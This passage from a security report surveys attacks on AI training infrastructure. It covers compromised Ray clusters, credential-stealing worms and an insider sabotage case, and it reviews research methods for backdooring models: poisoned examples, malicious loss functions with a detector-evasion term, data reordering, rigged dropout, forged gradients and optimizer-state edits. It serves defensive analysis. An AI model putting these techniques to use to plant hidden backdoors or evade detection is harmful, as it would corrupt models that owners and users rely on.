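Lumelsky and Elbaz's figure of more than 230,000 exposed servers appeared widely in the press. In their charts they credit Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, but they don't give the search they ran or explain how they checked the results. Elsewhere in the report they give the number as "over 200,000", and in a caption they call this a tenfold increase. That would put the earlier number at about 20,000, yet they also write that Oligo had seen only a few thousand servers in 2024. Lumelsky and Elbaz say some of the servers are honeypots but don't estimate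 how many.

Other sources give much lower numbers. *March 28, 2024* (2024) is from Censys, a company that scans the internet for exposed systems. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* cites unnamed "security scans". Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-48198 · Anyscale · Ray* covers the browser-based flaw, CVE-2025-62593, which doesn't require an exposed cluster.

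| Source | What it counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Censys | Hosts with an exposed Ray dashboard, March 2024 | 315 |
| Oligo Security | Exposed Ray servers, early 2024 | "Thousands" |
| Lumelsky and Elbaz | Exposed Ray servers, November 2025 | More than 230,000 |
| Daily Security Review | Publicly accessible Ray nodes | More than 5,000 |
| Positive Technologies | Instances vulnerable to the browser-based flaw | About 2,100 |

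Part of the disagreement comes from counting different things. Vumetric's *AI framework vulnerability is being used to compromise enterprise servers (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) carried a statement in which researchers said they had seen hundreds of compromised clusters in three weeks. Each cluster used one public address, and most contained hundreds to thousands of servers. An internet scan would count such a cluster once, although an attacker who got in could reach all of its servers. Censys' count of 315 hosts is therefore consistent with thousands of compromised servers.

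This can't explain the figure of 230,000, because it also comes from looking at the internet from outside. If each result were a separate cluster and more than half of the clusters had at least 100 machines, there would be more than 11 million exposed machines. Many of the results may be single machines, but honeypots probably explain much of the figure.

There is a precedent in Confluence, a program that companies use for shared documents. Baines, in *There Are Too Many Damn Honeypots*, found more than 235,000 Confluence honeypots on the internet and at most 4,000 real servers. Less than 2% of the apparent servers were real. If the same share applied to Ray, 230,000 results would contain about 3,800 real servers:

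230,000 × 4,000 / 239,000 ≈ 3,850

There is no evidence that Ray has the same share of honeypots as Confluence, so this only illustrates how far off a raw count can be. Still, a few thousand real servers would fit the lower counts much better. New honeypots may also account for much of the apparent growth in exposure since 2024. The figure of 230,000 is not a sound basis for estimating an operator's chance of being attacked.

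### Later attacks, to November 2026

Other criminals soon adopted the method. Using data from the security company TXOne Networks, Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, counted 803 attempts to exploit Ray's missing login in the last quarter of 2025, only 45 of them in October. Toyama links the attempts to several groups, including the botnets RondoDox, MooBot and KmsdBot. The count shows that attackers were interested in Ray, but not how many attempts succeeded. Some of the RondoDox requests may be the same ones that Godinho recorded as attempts on the browser-based flaw, and those would have failed.

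SentinelOne's *PCPJack* describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself), found in April 2026, that was designed to steal only credentials. It looks for Ray clusters, among other services, and submits a job to each cluster it finds. The job collects credentials and installs the worm. PCPJack also searches for cloud keys, login keys and the tokens that give programs access to Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. It contains no cryptocurrency miner, so a defender who watches only for high processor use could miss it. SentinelOne analysed the worm's code and doesn't say how many clusters it infected.

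The stolen keys matter for training because, as the worked inventory showed, a single cloud key may be enough to replace a checkpoint. SentinelOne thinks PCPJack's operators wanted to make money from spam, fraud and extortion, or by selling access. Someone who bought that access could use it to change a model, but SentinelOne reports no case of this.

CISA confirmed attacks on Ray when it listed CVE-2025-62593 in August 2026. The Next Web notes that CISA publishes no details of exploitation and lists the flaw's use in ransomware as unknown.

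Attackers have also targeted other AI software. Help Net Security's *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (2026) describes malware that had been spreading since April. Most of the victims appeared to run services such as LiteLLM, which passes requests to language models, and Ollama, which runs models on the user's own machine. The malware mined cryptocurrency and looked for more victims. The motive was the same, but these were mainly serving systems, so the case is little evidence about attacks on training.

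Intrusions in autumn 2026 came closer to model development. According to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), the security company Wiz counted at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications that reported incidents between October and early November. Attackers often took keys from environment variables. In two cases Wiz traced, someone tested the stolen keys within 30 minutes and used them days later to run AI models at the victims' expense. Wiz estimated the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices. It found no common vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group for all the intrusions.

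One of the platforms was Fireworks AI, which detected an intrusion on 6 October. An outsider had used internal credentials to read the environment variables of evaluation jobs, which test models, in a limited number of customer accounts. Fireworks said it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries. This is the company's own finding and doesn't prove there was no such access, but it at least addresses the question that the reports on ShadowRay leave open.

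### The ByteDance intern

All of these attackers came from outside. The best-known accusation against an insider comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. In October 2024 it said it had dismissed an intern in August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said its commercial products were unaffected, and rejected social media claims that the intern had disrupted thousands of GPUs and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses.

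Chinese media reported the following month that ByteDance had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, or about $1.1 million. The company's statement and the lawsuit are one side's allegations, and they don't establish how the jobs were disrupted or what the disruption cost. ByteDance also alleges sabotage by an insider, not a backdoor planted by an outsider.

### Why the lack of a known backdoor is weak evidence

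None of these cases shows an outsider planting a backdoor in a model through a training cluster. How reassuring this is depends on whether anyone would have noticed and reported such an attack. Suppose that p is the probability, before looking at the record, that an attack of this kind has happened, and that r is the probability that it would have become public if it had. If there is no public report, the probability falls to

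p × (1 − r) / (1 − p × r)

As an illustration, the prior probability p of such an attack could be 10%. If 90% of such attacks became public, the lack of a report would reduce that probability to about 1%. If only 5% became public, the probability would still be about 9.5%.

The second value of r is probably closer to the truth. The first ShadowRay campaign took about seven months to come to light, even though miners use a lot of computing power and keep connecting to mining pools, and the attackers left their commands in a job history that anyone could read. An attacker who changed a few parameters and left would create far less evidence. Even if the owner found the backdoor, they might not disclose it publicly.

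The motives of the known attackers are a better reason to think such attacks are rare. Mining pays within days, and stolen keys are easy to use or sell. A backdoor is valuable only if the owner finishes the model and uses it in a way the attacker can exploit, which could take months. The criminals behind ShadowRay therefore had little reason to plant one. A government or a competitor might have a reason, but would be more likely to avoid the noisy activity that exposed the ShadowRay campaigns.

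## Poisoning the data or the loss while a model trains

An attacker who did want to change what a model learns would not have to edit the stored dataset. A training step also depends on the examples in memory, the code that computes the loss, and random numbers, which decide the order of the examples and often part of the calculation. An attacker with the right access can interfere with any of these:

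| What the attacker changes | Access needed | What still looks normal |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in memory | Write access to the object store or a worker's memory | Dataset files and training code |
| Loss computation | Control of the function that computes the loss | Dataset files, and the examples as the job loads them |
| Order of the examples | Control of the data loader or the storage software beneath it | Dataset files and each individual example |
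| Random choices inside the model | Control of the library function that makes them | Dataset files, loaded examples, their order and the loss formula |

Researchers have tested poisoned examples on language models with up to 13 billion parameters, but the papers discussed below for the other three methods didn't test any models that write text. Those papers date from 2020 to 2023, and their experiments used image classifiers and small text classifiers, which only choose a label from a list.

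### Altering examples in memory

The job's own code, or anyone with root access to the machine, can change a batch before it goes to the GPU. By then, text has usually been converted to tokens, numbers that stand for words or parts of words. The rest of the step runs correctly on the wrong data, and the all-reduce carries the effect into every replica, so an attacker may need access to only one worker.

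The closest evidence on how many examples the attacker would have to alter comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained models of each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for balancing model size against data, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

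The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The models were meant to learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. This behaviour is harmless and can be measured during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors can be measured only after further training.

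The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. To test it, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and an increase of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably broken down. The models trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended with increases of more than 200.

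The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. The poisoned share of its data was therefore

250 × 1,680 / 260,000,000,000 = 420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

or about one token in 620,000. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens.

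The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a pretrained model into a usable product. Here the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They fitted a formula to the success rate, where n is the number of training examples and β the number of poisoned ones:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

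With 20 poisoned examples, the success rate given by the formula falls only from 61% to 49% as the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, even though the poisoned share falls from 2% to 0.02%. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit their data about as well.

An intruder in a cluster could also decide how to spread the poison over the batches. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose public intermediate checkpoints let them resume its training halfway through. The backdoor made the model switch from English to German. They poisoned 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples in every batch, every second batch or every fifth batch. The frequency of poisoned batches made little difference, but when each contained more poison, the model needed more poisoned examples in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that a model has to make a certain number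 of updates on poisoned data, and that packing the examples into fewer batches gives it fewer updates, but they did not test this explanation.

Souly and colleagues also trained the model on batches of only poisoned examples. Four such batches were enough for a high success rate, whether the model had already seen 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. At 1,024 examples per batch, this is about 4,100 poisoned examples, far more than 250, but it takes only four steps. At the pace estimated earlier for Llama 3 405B, four steps would take less than 30 seconds and fit easily between two checkpoints. However, the attacker would need to control the data on every worker. An intruder on one of eight workers could poison at most an eighth of each batch, which is close to the 10% that Souly and colleagues tested.

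In these experiments, the researchers added the poison to the training data themselves, to simulate an outsider who plants documents on the web, and the training software ran normally. Their count shows how much poison a model has to train on, but not how hard it is for an intruder in the cluster to find the right place in memory, change the tokens without crashing the job and keep access after a restart. In other respects an intruder has an easier task than someone who plants web pages, and can repeat the attack if the effect fades. The figure of 250 is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for an in-memory attack.

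The effect of poisoned data depends heavily on when the model trains on it. In the fine-tuning experiments, poison concentrated at the start was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed removed the backdoor. At the end, 100 or more poisoned examples worked well if the learning rate (the size of the updates) stayed constant, but they were much less effective if it fell steadily during the run, as it does in many training runs. An intruder who poisons only the last few steps may therefore achieve less than expected from the number of poisoned examples.

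Further training may also remove a backdoor planted during pretraining. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the backdoor almost disappeared. But this test favoured the defender because the examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, which the owner of a real model wouldn't know. An intruder who still had access during fine-tuning could also plant the backdoor then.

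### Changing the loss computation

An attacker who controls the function that computes the loss can make a job train on the wrong examples even when it loads the right ones. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes such an attack and calls it "blind" because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. The attacker needs to know only the task, the general kind of data and the likely model designs.

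The code could arrive by several of the paths in the earlier inventory, such as a software package or the team's repository. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov changed the source code, which a comparison with a clean version would reveal. An attacker already running code inside a worker could instead replace the function in memory and leave the source file unchanged, although Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test this.

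In each step, the malicious function receives a batch of examples x with their correct labels y. It makes altered copies x* that contain the trigger and gives them the labels y* that the attacker wants. It runs the model on both and returns a combined loss:

ℓ_blind = α₀ × ℓ_m + α₁ × ℓ_m* + α₂ × ℓ_ev

- ℓ_m is the main loss, which measures the model's errors on the real examples. Without it, the model would stop learning its proper task.
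- ℓ_m* is the backdoor loss, which measures how far the model is from giving the attacker's labels to the altered copies.
- ℓ_ev is an optional evasion loss. It penalizes the model for signs that a particular backdoor detector looks for.
- α₀, α₁ and α₂ are weights that set the balance between the three losses. They can't be negative and add up to 1.

The training loop treats the result like any other loss. The altered copies exist only briefly in memory and never enter the dataset.

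A blind attacker can't try out different weights and keep the best ones. The function therefore calculates them during training with the multiple gradient descent algorithm. This computes a separate gradient for each loss and chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the gradients as short as possible. Suppose the main gradient has length 1, the backdoor gradient has length 3, and the two are at right angles. The algorithm minimizes

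(α₀ × 1)² + (α₁ × 3)², with α₀ + α₁ = 1

which gives α₀ = 0.9 and α₁ = 0.1. The combined gradient then has a length of 0.9 in the main task's direction and 0.3 in the backdoor's. A small step against it reduces the main loss at a rate of 0.9 × 1 and the backdoor loss at a rate of 0.3 × 3, which are equal. Neither task drowns out the other.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov consider this balancing essential, but one of their experiments suggests that equal, fixed weights can work nearly as well. They trained a model to read two-digit handwritten numbers, with one trigger that made it add the digits and another that made it multiply them. The backdoors gave the attacker's answer about 95% of the time with calculated weights and 93% to 94% of the time with equal, fixed weights. Accuracy on the main task was 1.6 percentage points lower with the fixed weights.

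Their only test on text used RoBERTa, a small language model, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The loss function replaced a random part of a review with "Ed Wood", the name of a director known for bad films, and labelled the result as positive. The backdoored model then classified 98% of reviews containing the name as positive, compared with 53% for a clean model. The attack barely changed accuracy on ordinary reviews, which was 91.3% with it and 91.4% without. In an image classifier trained from scratch, a pattern of nine pixels made the model classify images as "hen" 99% of the time, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 65.3%. An owner who checked only overall accuracy would not have noticed either backdoor.

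The attack requires extra computation because, for each attacked batch, the model has to process the altered copies and the function has to compute two more sets of gradients to find the weights. The attacker can reduce this computation by waiting until the model has almost finished learning. Alternatively, the function can attack only 10% of the batches and replace half of the examples in each, which affects 5% of the examples. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that time and memory use vary too much between systems to reveal the attack, except where a model has a known, stable baseline. A team that runs the same job every week on the same machines may well have such a baseline.

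"Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models" proposes checking the computational graph, the record of operations that led from the inputs to the loss. The backdoor loss adds operations to this graph, so the job can compare the graph in every step with a signed copy that an expert has approved. This works only if the attacker controls only the loss function, since an intruder who controls the whole worker process could also disable the comparison. Reading the code is a simpler protection against a malicious package, because the extra operations are visible in the loss function. Testing the finished model is less reliable, since the evasion loss defeated several kinds of backdoor detector in the paper's experiments.

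For a model that writes text, the malicious function would have to supply a whole poisoned continuation rather than just a label, because training compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. That is easy if the planted behaviour is gibberish or a fixed sentence, but much harder if the model is supposed to write subtly insecure code in response to text the attacker has never seen.

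### Changing the order of the examples

Training normally relies on each batch being a roughly random sample of the data. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can exploit this by reordering the data, without changing any examples. The attacker must control something that delivers the data, such as the data loader, the operating system or the storage software, but doesn't need access to the model.

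The order matters because every update changes the parameters from which the next gradient is computed. Write θ for the parameters, η for the learning rate and L_j for the loss on batch j. After N batches of plain gradient descent,

θ_end = θ_start − η × Σ_j ∇L_j + η² × Σ_j Σ_(k<j) ∇²L_j ∇L_k + smaller terms

where ∇ stands for the gradient and ∇² for the second derivatives, all taken at θ_start. The first sum is the same in any order. The second depends on the order because it combines each batch with the batches that came before it.

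A model with one parameter shows how the order of examples affects training. Example A pulls the parameter towards 1 with the loss ½(θ − 1)², and example B pulls it towards −1 with ½(θ + 1)². Training starts at 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. If A comes first, the parameter moves to 0.1 and then to −0.01. If B comes first, it ends at 0.01. The later example has slightly more influence. With a learning rate of 0.5, the two results would be −0.25 and 0.25. An attacker can produce this effect repeatedly by sorting the data.

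In the experiments, the attacker let the first epoch (a full pass through the data) go by unchanged, recorded the examples and used them to train a small model of their own. From then on, this surrogate model's losses showed which examples were probably hard for the real model. The attacker sorted the data by these losses, for example from hardest to easiest. The attack either changed the order of whole batches or regrouped the individual examples into new batches. The table gives the range of test accuracy over four ways of sorting, with 32 examples per batch:

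| Dataset | Normal order | Whole batches reordered | Examples regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images, 10 classes) | 90.5% | 78.2% to 79.7% | 26.1% to 31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (images, 100 classes) | 75.6% | 51.5% to 54.0% | 18.0% to 31.4% |
| AG News (news articles, 4 topics) | 90.9% | 90.4% to 91.8% | 56.5% to 89.2% |

Regrouping did even more damage than these figures show, because they come from each model's best epoch. For the regrouping attack, that was the first epoch, before the attacker had changed anything. Afterwards the image models did little better than guessing. Reordering whole batches was much weaker and had almost no effect on the news classifier. When Shumailov and colleagues put together new batches in every epoch, reordering them lowered accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points on any dataset, but regrouping still ruined the CIFAR-10 models.

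A collapse in accuracy is easy to notice, though the owner might take it for a bug. A backdoor would be harder to spot, and Shumailov and colleagues managed to plant one using only real examples. They first computed the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce. They then drew 300 random batches of ordinary images and trained on the one with the most similar gradient:

minimize ‖∇L(poisoned batch) − ∇L(real batch)‖

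The attack updates the model almost as if it had trained on poisoned data. Although the attack is described as reordering, it can repeat or omit examples, so a reliable log of the examples used in each step would show that something was wrong.

The backdoor worked best with a conspicuous pattern that covered the whole image. With batches of 32 and access to the model, this trigger produced the attacker's label 91% of the time, give or take 13 points between target classes. Without access to the model, it produced that label 56% of the time, compared with more than 99% for ordinary poisoned images. A less conspicuous trigger of nine white lines produced the attacker's label 34% of the time with access and 18% without. A clean model would give the same label about 11% of the time.

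The results on text suggest that the attack would be difficult to use on a large language model. Shumailov and colleagues planted a backdoor triggered by 50 commas in a small news classifier. When the attacker had access to the model, the backdoor worked 69% of the time with batches of 32, but only 5% of the time with batches of 128. Language models are often trained with even larger batches, such as Pythia's batches of 1,024 examples. Many language models are also trained on most of their data only once, so the attacker couldn't use a first epoch to rank the examples and would need a copy of the dataset beforehand.

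Souly and colleagues cite a related 2025 method by Bouaziz and colleagues for language models. During pretraining, it teaches a model to answer chosen prompts with responses that never appear in the training data. It uses gradients to work out what other text will teach those responses. The attacker adds this text to the data, so the method is data poisoning rather than reordering, but searching the data for the planted behaviour would again find nothing.

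### Controlling random choices

Dropout prevents a model from relying too heavily on a few of its neurons. During training, a dropout layer sets a random share of the values passing through it to zero, often half, and scales up the rest. *Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) describes an attacker who chooses which values to drop.

The attacker follows the dropout layer's other rules. If the dropout rate is r, each value v becomes either 0 or v / (1 − r), and the layer drops the expected number of values. A tool that checked the layer's inputs and outputs against these rules would find no error. The attacker needs control of the dropout function, for instance through a compromised library, and some versions of the attack also need the examples' correct labels.

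The simplest version of the attack drops the largest values, which probably carry most of the information. It almost completely stopped the models from learning. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 82.8% to 10.5%, about the same as guessing. A lower dropout rate leaves the attacker fewer values to remove, and at a rate of 10% the models largely recovered.

A more selective version drops everything that comes from examples of one class, so the model hardly ever learns from them. On CIFAR-100, the attacked model recognized none of the apples in the test set, compared with 80% without the attack. Overall accuracy fell only from 60.9% to 59.7%, because apples are one of 100 classes.

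The subtlest version sets aside 10% of the layer's neurons and feeds them only a few examples of the chosen class. These neurons develop a bias towards that class, while the others train almost normally. The attacked model recognized 98% of the apples, but it also mistook so many other things for apples that the share of its "apple" answers that were correct fell from 81.7% to 47.1%. Its overall accuracy was 61.2%, slightly above the normal average. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, ten examples were enough if the attack happened in the first half of training.

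The results for the subtlest version need some caution because Yuan and colleagues compared the best of several attacked models with the average of five normal ones. They reasoned that an attacker can train repeatedly and pick the best result. A dishonest cloud provider could do that, but an intruder in someone else's training run gets only one attempt. They also tried a version that needs no labels, once in each of the 12 epochs of CIFAR-10 training. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 to 9.4 percentage points, and the larger losses would be easy to notice.

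Yuan and colleagues also argue that the attack is deniable, because ordinary dropout could in principle have made the same choices. This is unconvincing for the version that drops a whole class. Even if the layer had only 100 values for each example, a fair dropout rate of one half would remove all of them with a probability of

(1/2)^100 ≈ 8 × 10^(−31)

A record of the dropped values would therefore be strong evidence of tampering, but such records are large and training jobs don't normally keep them. Yuan and colleagues suggest generating the random numbers in protected hardware that signs them, or using a cryptographic method that lets someone verify them later.

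Manipulating dropout is probably the least useful of these methods against a large language model. The experiments covered only image classifiers with dropout close to the final layer, and some language models train without dropout. The implementation took about as much effort as modifying the training framework, and an attacker who can modify the framework could usually change the loss or the parameters instead, with more control over the result.

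## Changing gradients, parameters and jobs

Poisoned data and altered loss functions affect a model only through the gradients they produce. An attacker who controls a worker can instead send a false gradient or write new values directly into the parameters and optimizer state. An attacker who can modify training jobs may not need to alter the memory of a running process.

### What one worker can do to the average

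Suppose four workers train copies of the same model, and consider just one of its parameters. Three honest workers compute gradients of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for it. The attacker controls the fourth worker and wants the all-reduce to return an average of −1.0. The four values must then add up to −4.0. The honest ones add up to 3.0, so the attacker has to send −7.0:

(1.0 + 1.2 + 0.8 − 7.0) / 4 = −4.0 / 4 = −1.0

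With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.1, all four workers now raise the parameter by 0.1. If the fourth had sent its true gradient of 1.0, they would have lowered it by 0.1. Because every replica makes the same wrong update, they stay identical, and comparing them afterwards does not reveal the tampering.

To control the average across N workers, an attacker with one worker sends N times the desired average, minus the sum of the honest gradients. The attacker usually can't see that sum but can estimate it from the gradient of their own batch. With 64 workers and an honest average of 1.0, the attacker would have to send −127 to change the average to −1.0. Checking individual gradients would reveal such a value, but an ordinary all-reduce accepts it. Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik write in *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) that a single worker can drive a model trained by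 simple averaging arbitrarily far from the intended result. "Byzantine" is the usual term for a participant that breaks the protocol through malice or failure.

Someone who can alter the unencrypted traffic between workers could do the same without controlling any of them. In a ring all-reduce, the workers first pass partial sums around the ring, then the finished results. If all four workers were honest and the fourth sent 1.0, subtracting 8.0 from a partial sum would again give everyone an average of −1.0. Altering a finished result would affect only the workers further along the ring, so their replicas would no longer match the others.

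Many jobs use gradient clipping, which scales down the averaged gradient if its length exceeds a limit. This restricts the size of the attacker's step but not its direction. If the attacker in the example sent −700, the average would be about −174, and a clipping limit of 1 would reduce it to −1. In a model with many parameters, clipping would shrink the honest part of the gradient by the same factor as the attacker's part.

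The Adam optimizer offers some resistance to a brief attack. Leaving out minor corrections, it updates the momentum m, the variance v and the parameter θ as follows, where g is the averaged gradient and η the learning rate:

m_new = 0.9 × m + 0.1 × g

v_new = 0.999 × v + 0.001 × g²

θ_new = θ − η × m_new / √v_new

If g has been 1.0 for a long time, m and v are both 1. A single false average of −1.0 lowers m only to 0.8, so the parameter still moves in the honest direction. The attacker has to repeat the false average for seven steps before m becomes negative. After a long attack, honest gradients also need seven steps to make m positive again.

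An attacker who only wants to waste the owner's money can use much cruder values. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied hardware faults by flipping bits in a GPU's calculations while it trained small language models. When a gradient became so large that its computed length overflowed to infinity, clipping divided by infinity and set the whole gradient to zero. The step's work was lost because the optimizer then updated the parameters using only its old momentum. On a cluster, one worker could discard the work of all the others this way, although Altenbernd and colleagues used a single GPU and did not test this.

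### Staying within normal variation

The three honest gradients in the example have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An attacker who sent 0.7 would hardly stand out, since one of the honest workers sent 0.8, and would lower the average only to 0.925. But the attacker's differences would add up over many steps because they always go the same way, while the honest workers' differences would largely cancel out. If the gradients kept varying like this for 100 steps, the attacker would lower the sum of the averages by 7.5, and the honest workers' random variation would typically change it by about 0.9. In real training, the gradient would increasingly push the parameter back as it moved away from its best value.

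*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that small, consistent shifts could defeat the defences of the time, which replaced the plain average with rules that discard or limit outliers. In the paper's setup, each worker sent its parameters, rather than gradients, to a central server that combined them. Most large clusters now use an all-reduce instead of a central server, but an attacker can shift gradients by the same method.

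In one of the paper's examples, an attacker controls 24 of 50 workers and needs two honest ones to form a majority. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which is about two workers out of 50. If all the corrupted workers send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations, two honest workers will probably have sent something higher. The attacker's value is then the median, and a rule that keeps values near the median will accept it. The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the corrupted workers' own data.

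Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on small image classifiers. With 20% of the workers corrupted and a shift of one standard deviation, the CIFAR-10 model lost 28% of its accuracy under plain averaging and between 45% and 66% under three outlier-resistant rules. Plain averaging did best because it averaged the shift over all the workers, whereas the other rules often selected the attacker's values.

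They also planted a backdoor triggered by a bright square in the corner of an image. This time the attacker controlled 12 of 51 workers, trained a copy of the model on images with the square, and kept each parameter within 0.2 standard deviations of the mean. The results for CIFAR-10 were:

| How the server combined the workers' values | Accuracy on ordinary images | Images with the square that got the attacker's label |
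|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The model's accuracy without an attack was 59.6%. Plain averaging resisted the backdoor in this test, but it is not a defence. In another test, on handwritten digits, Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes and gave the backdoor more weight. The backdoor then worked every time under plain averaging, and the model was 95.6% accurate on ordinary images.

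Later researchers responded by having each worker send a running average of its recent gradients. This evens out random differences between honest workers, which makes malicious gradients harder to disguise. Malinovsky and colleagues combined it with outlier-resistant averaging and a newer optimizer, Muon, in a simulation with 25 workers, five of them malicious. An adaptive attack still lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%, and accuracy on its worst class from 72.4% to 25.1%. Under the same attack, accuracy varied widely with the weight given to each new gradient in the running average. It was 51.0% at a weight of 3%, 82.7% at 30%, and 73.4% with no averaging over time. Malinovsky and colleagues do not claim that their method would secure a real cluster.

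Most training clusters in a single data centre use plain averaging, so an attacker doesn't need to keep gradient changes small to get them through the all-reduce. Keeping them small matters when someone monitors individual workers for unusual gradients.

### Copied and split models

The effect of editing parameters directly depends on how the workers store them. PyTorch's standard method keeps a full copy on every worker. If an attacker adds 0.5 to one parameter on worker 5 of the eight-GPU example cluster, worker 5 computes its gradients with a slightly different model, and these gradients make up an eighth of the average. But all eight workers apply the same averaged gradient, so worker 5's copy of the parameter changes by the same amount as the other copies and stays 0.5 above them.

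Only weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, closes the gap, and it does so slowly. Altenbernd and colleagues used a learning rate of at most 0.0002 and a weight decay of 0.01 for their largest model. With those settings, the gap would take at least 350,000 steps to halve.

Worker 0 writes the checkpoint, so an edit on worker 5 disappears when the run resumes, apart from its slight effect on the gradients. The same edit on worker 0 goes into the checkpoint in full, and PyTorch copies it to every worker at the next restart. Until that restart, comparing worker 0 with the others would reveal the edit.

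If the workers split the parameters among themselves, as in the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, each piece has one owner and the others fetch it when they need it. An edit on any worker then affects calculations across the cluster once the others fetch the piece. Each worker normally saves its own piece, so the edit also reaches the next checkpoint. But all the gradients now come from the altered model, so training can correct the edit if it increases the loss.

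Some clusters split the model by layers, in an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. Each group of workers holds a few layers, passes its activations forward to the next group and passes gradients back. Dang and colleagues note that faults can spread along these connections. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, measured the damage for training over the internet on machines that belong to different people. They trained a 600-million-parameter language model on 128 workers, arranged in 16 stages with eight workers each. Two workers in each stage were malicious, but only a quarter of the attackers were active at a time. The normal loss at the end of training was 3.82. Without a defence, the attacks raised it to these values:

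| What the malicious workers sent | Loss with false activations | Loss with false gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Only zeros | 11.76 | 3.94 |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | 7.68 | 10.16 |
| Random values within the normal range | 7.68 | 4.18 |
| The correct values with the sign reversed | 4.11 | 3.89 |

A loss of 11.76 is about what a model would score if it gave each of Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens the same probability. "A Little Is Enough" inspired the attack that sends random values within the normal range. This attack raised the loss about half as much as sending zeros did when applied to activations, but it did much less damage when applied to gradients. The gradients in this table pass between layers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues assumed that the later averaging of parameter gradients was honest. Their detector missed the reversed gradients completely, but these barely affected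 the loss.

### Which edits last

An edit to the parameters tends to fade if it makes the model worse at predicting its training data, because the gradients then push against it. The gradients don't push against an edit that affects the model's behavior only when a trigger appears, if that trigger is absent from the data. Such an edit may still fade, as some of the backdoors planted by Souly and colleagues did, because training changes the same parameters for other reasons.

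Edits to Adam's optimizer state fade at known rates. The table assumes that the gradient is otherwise steady:

| Edit | Immediate effect | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum changed | Pushes the parameter in a chosen direction | The edit halves about every 7 steps and is below 1% after 44 |
| Variance multiplied by 10,000 | Makes updates 100 times smaller | Updates are still 10 times smaller after 4,600 steps |
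| Variance set to zero | Makes the next update about 32 times larger | Updates are about 3 times larger after 100 steps |
| Variance set to infinity | Stops all gradient-based updates to the parameter | Permanent until someone resets it |

The parameter stays changed after the optimizer state has recovered from tampering. If an attacker adds Δ to the momentum, the parameter moves by a total of about 9 × η × Δ / √v. Later gradients correct this shift only if it increased the loss.

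Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults with gradient clipping turned off and saw infinite variance freeze training. *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026) reports an experiment in which the optimizer randomly skipped updates to one of its two averages, momentum or variance, while training a 60-million-parameter model. Skipping momentum updates destabilized training far more than skipping variance updates, which gradually worsened the final loss. Tampering with momentum is therefore likely to be more noticeable than tampering with variance, which lasts longer.

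The learning rate usually follows a schedule. If the job calculates it from the step number, an edit to the current value lasts for one step. Some schedules calculate each value from the previous one, so an edit carries forward. An attacker can also change the schedule itself. If each worker holds a full copy of the model and only one has an altered learning rate, its copy gradually drifts from the rest.

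Most evidence on how well training recovers comes from accidental faults. In one of Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments, a one-step fault at step 500 of a 1,000-step run had no measurable effect on the final loss, but a nine-step fault raised it from 4.30 to 4.35. In longer runs with repeated faults, each fault set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. In another experiment, every run with faults ended with different parameters from the fault-free run, even those with the same loss. A deliberate edit could be harder for training to undo, because the attacker can choose one that doesn't affect the loss.

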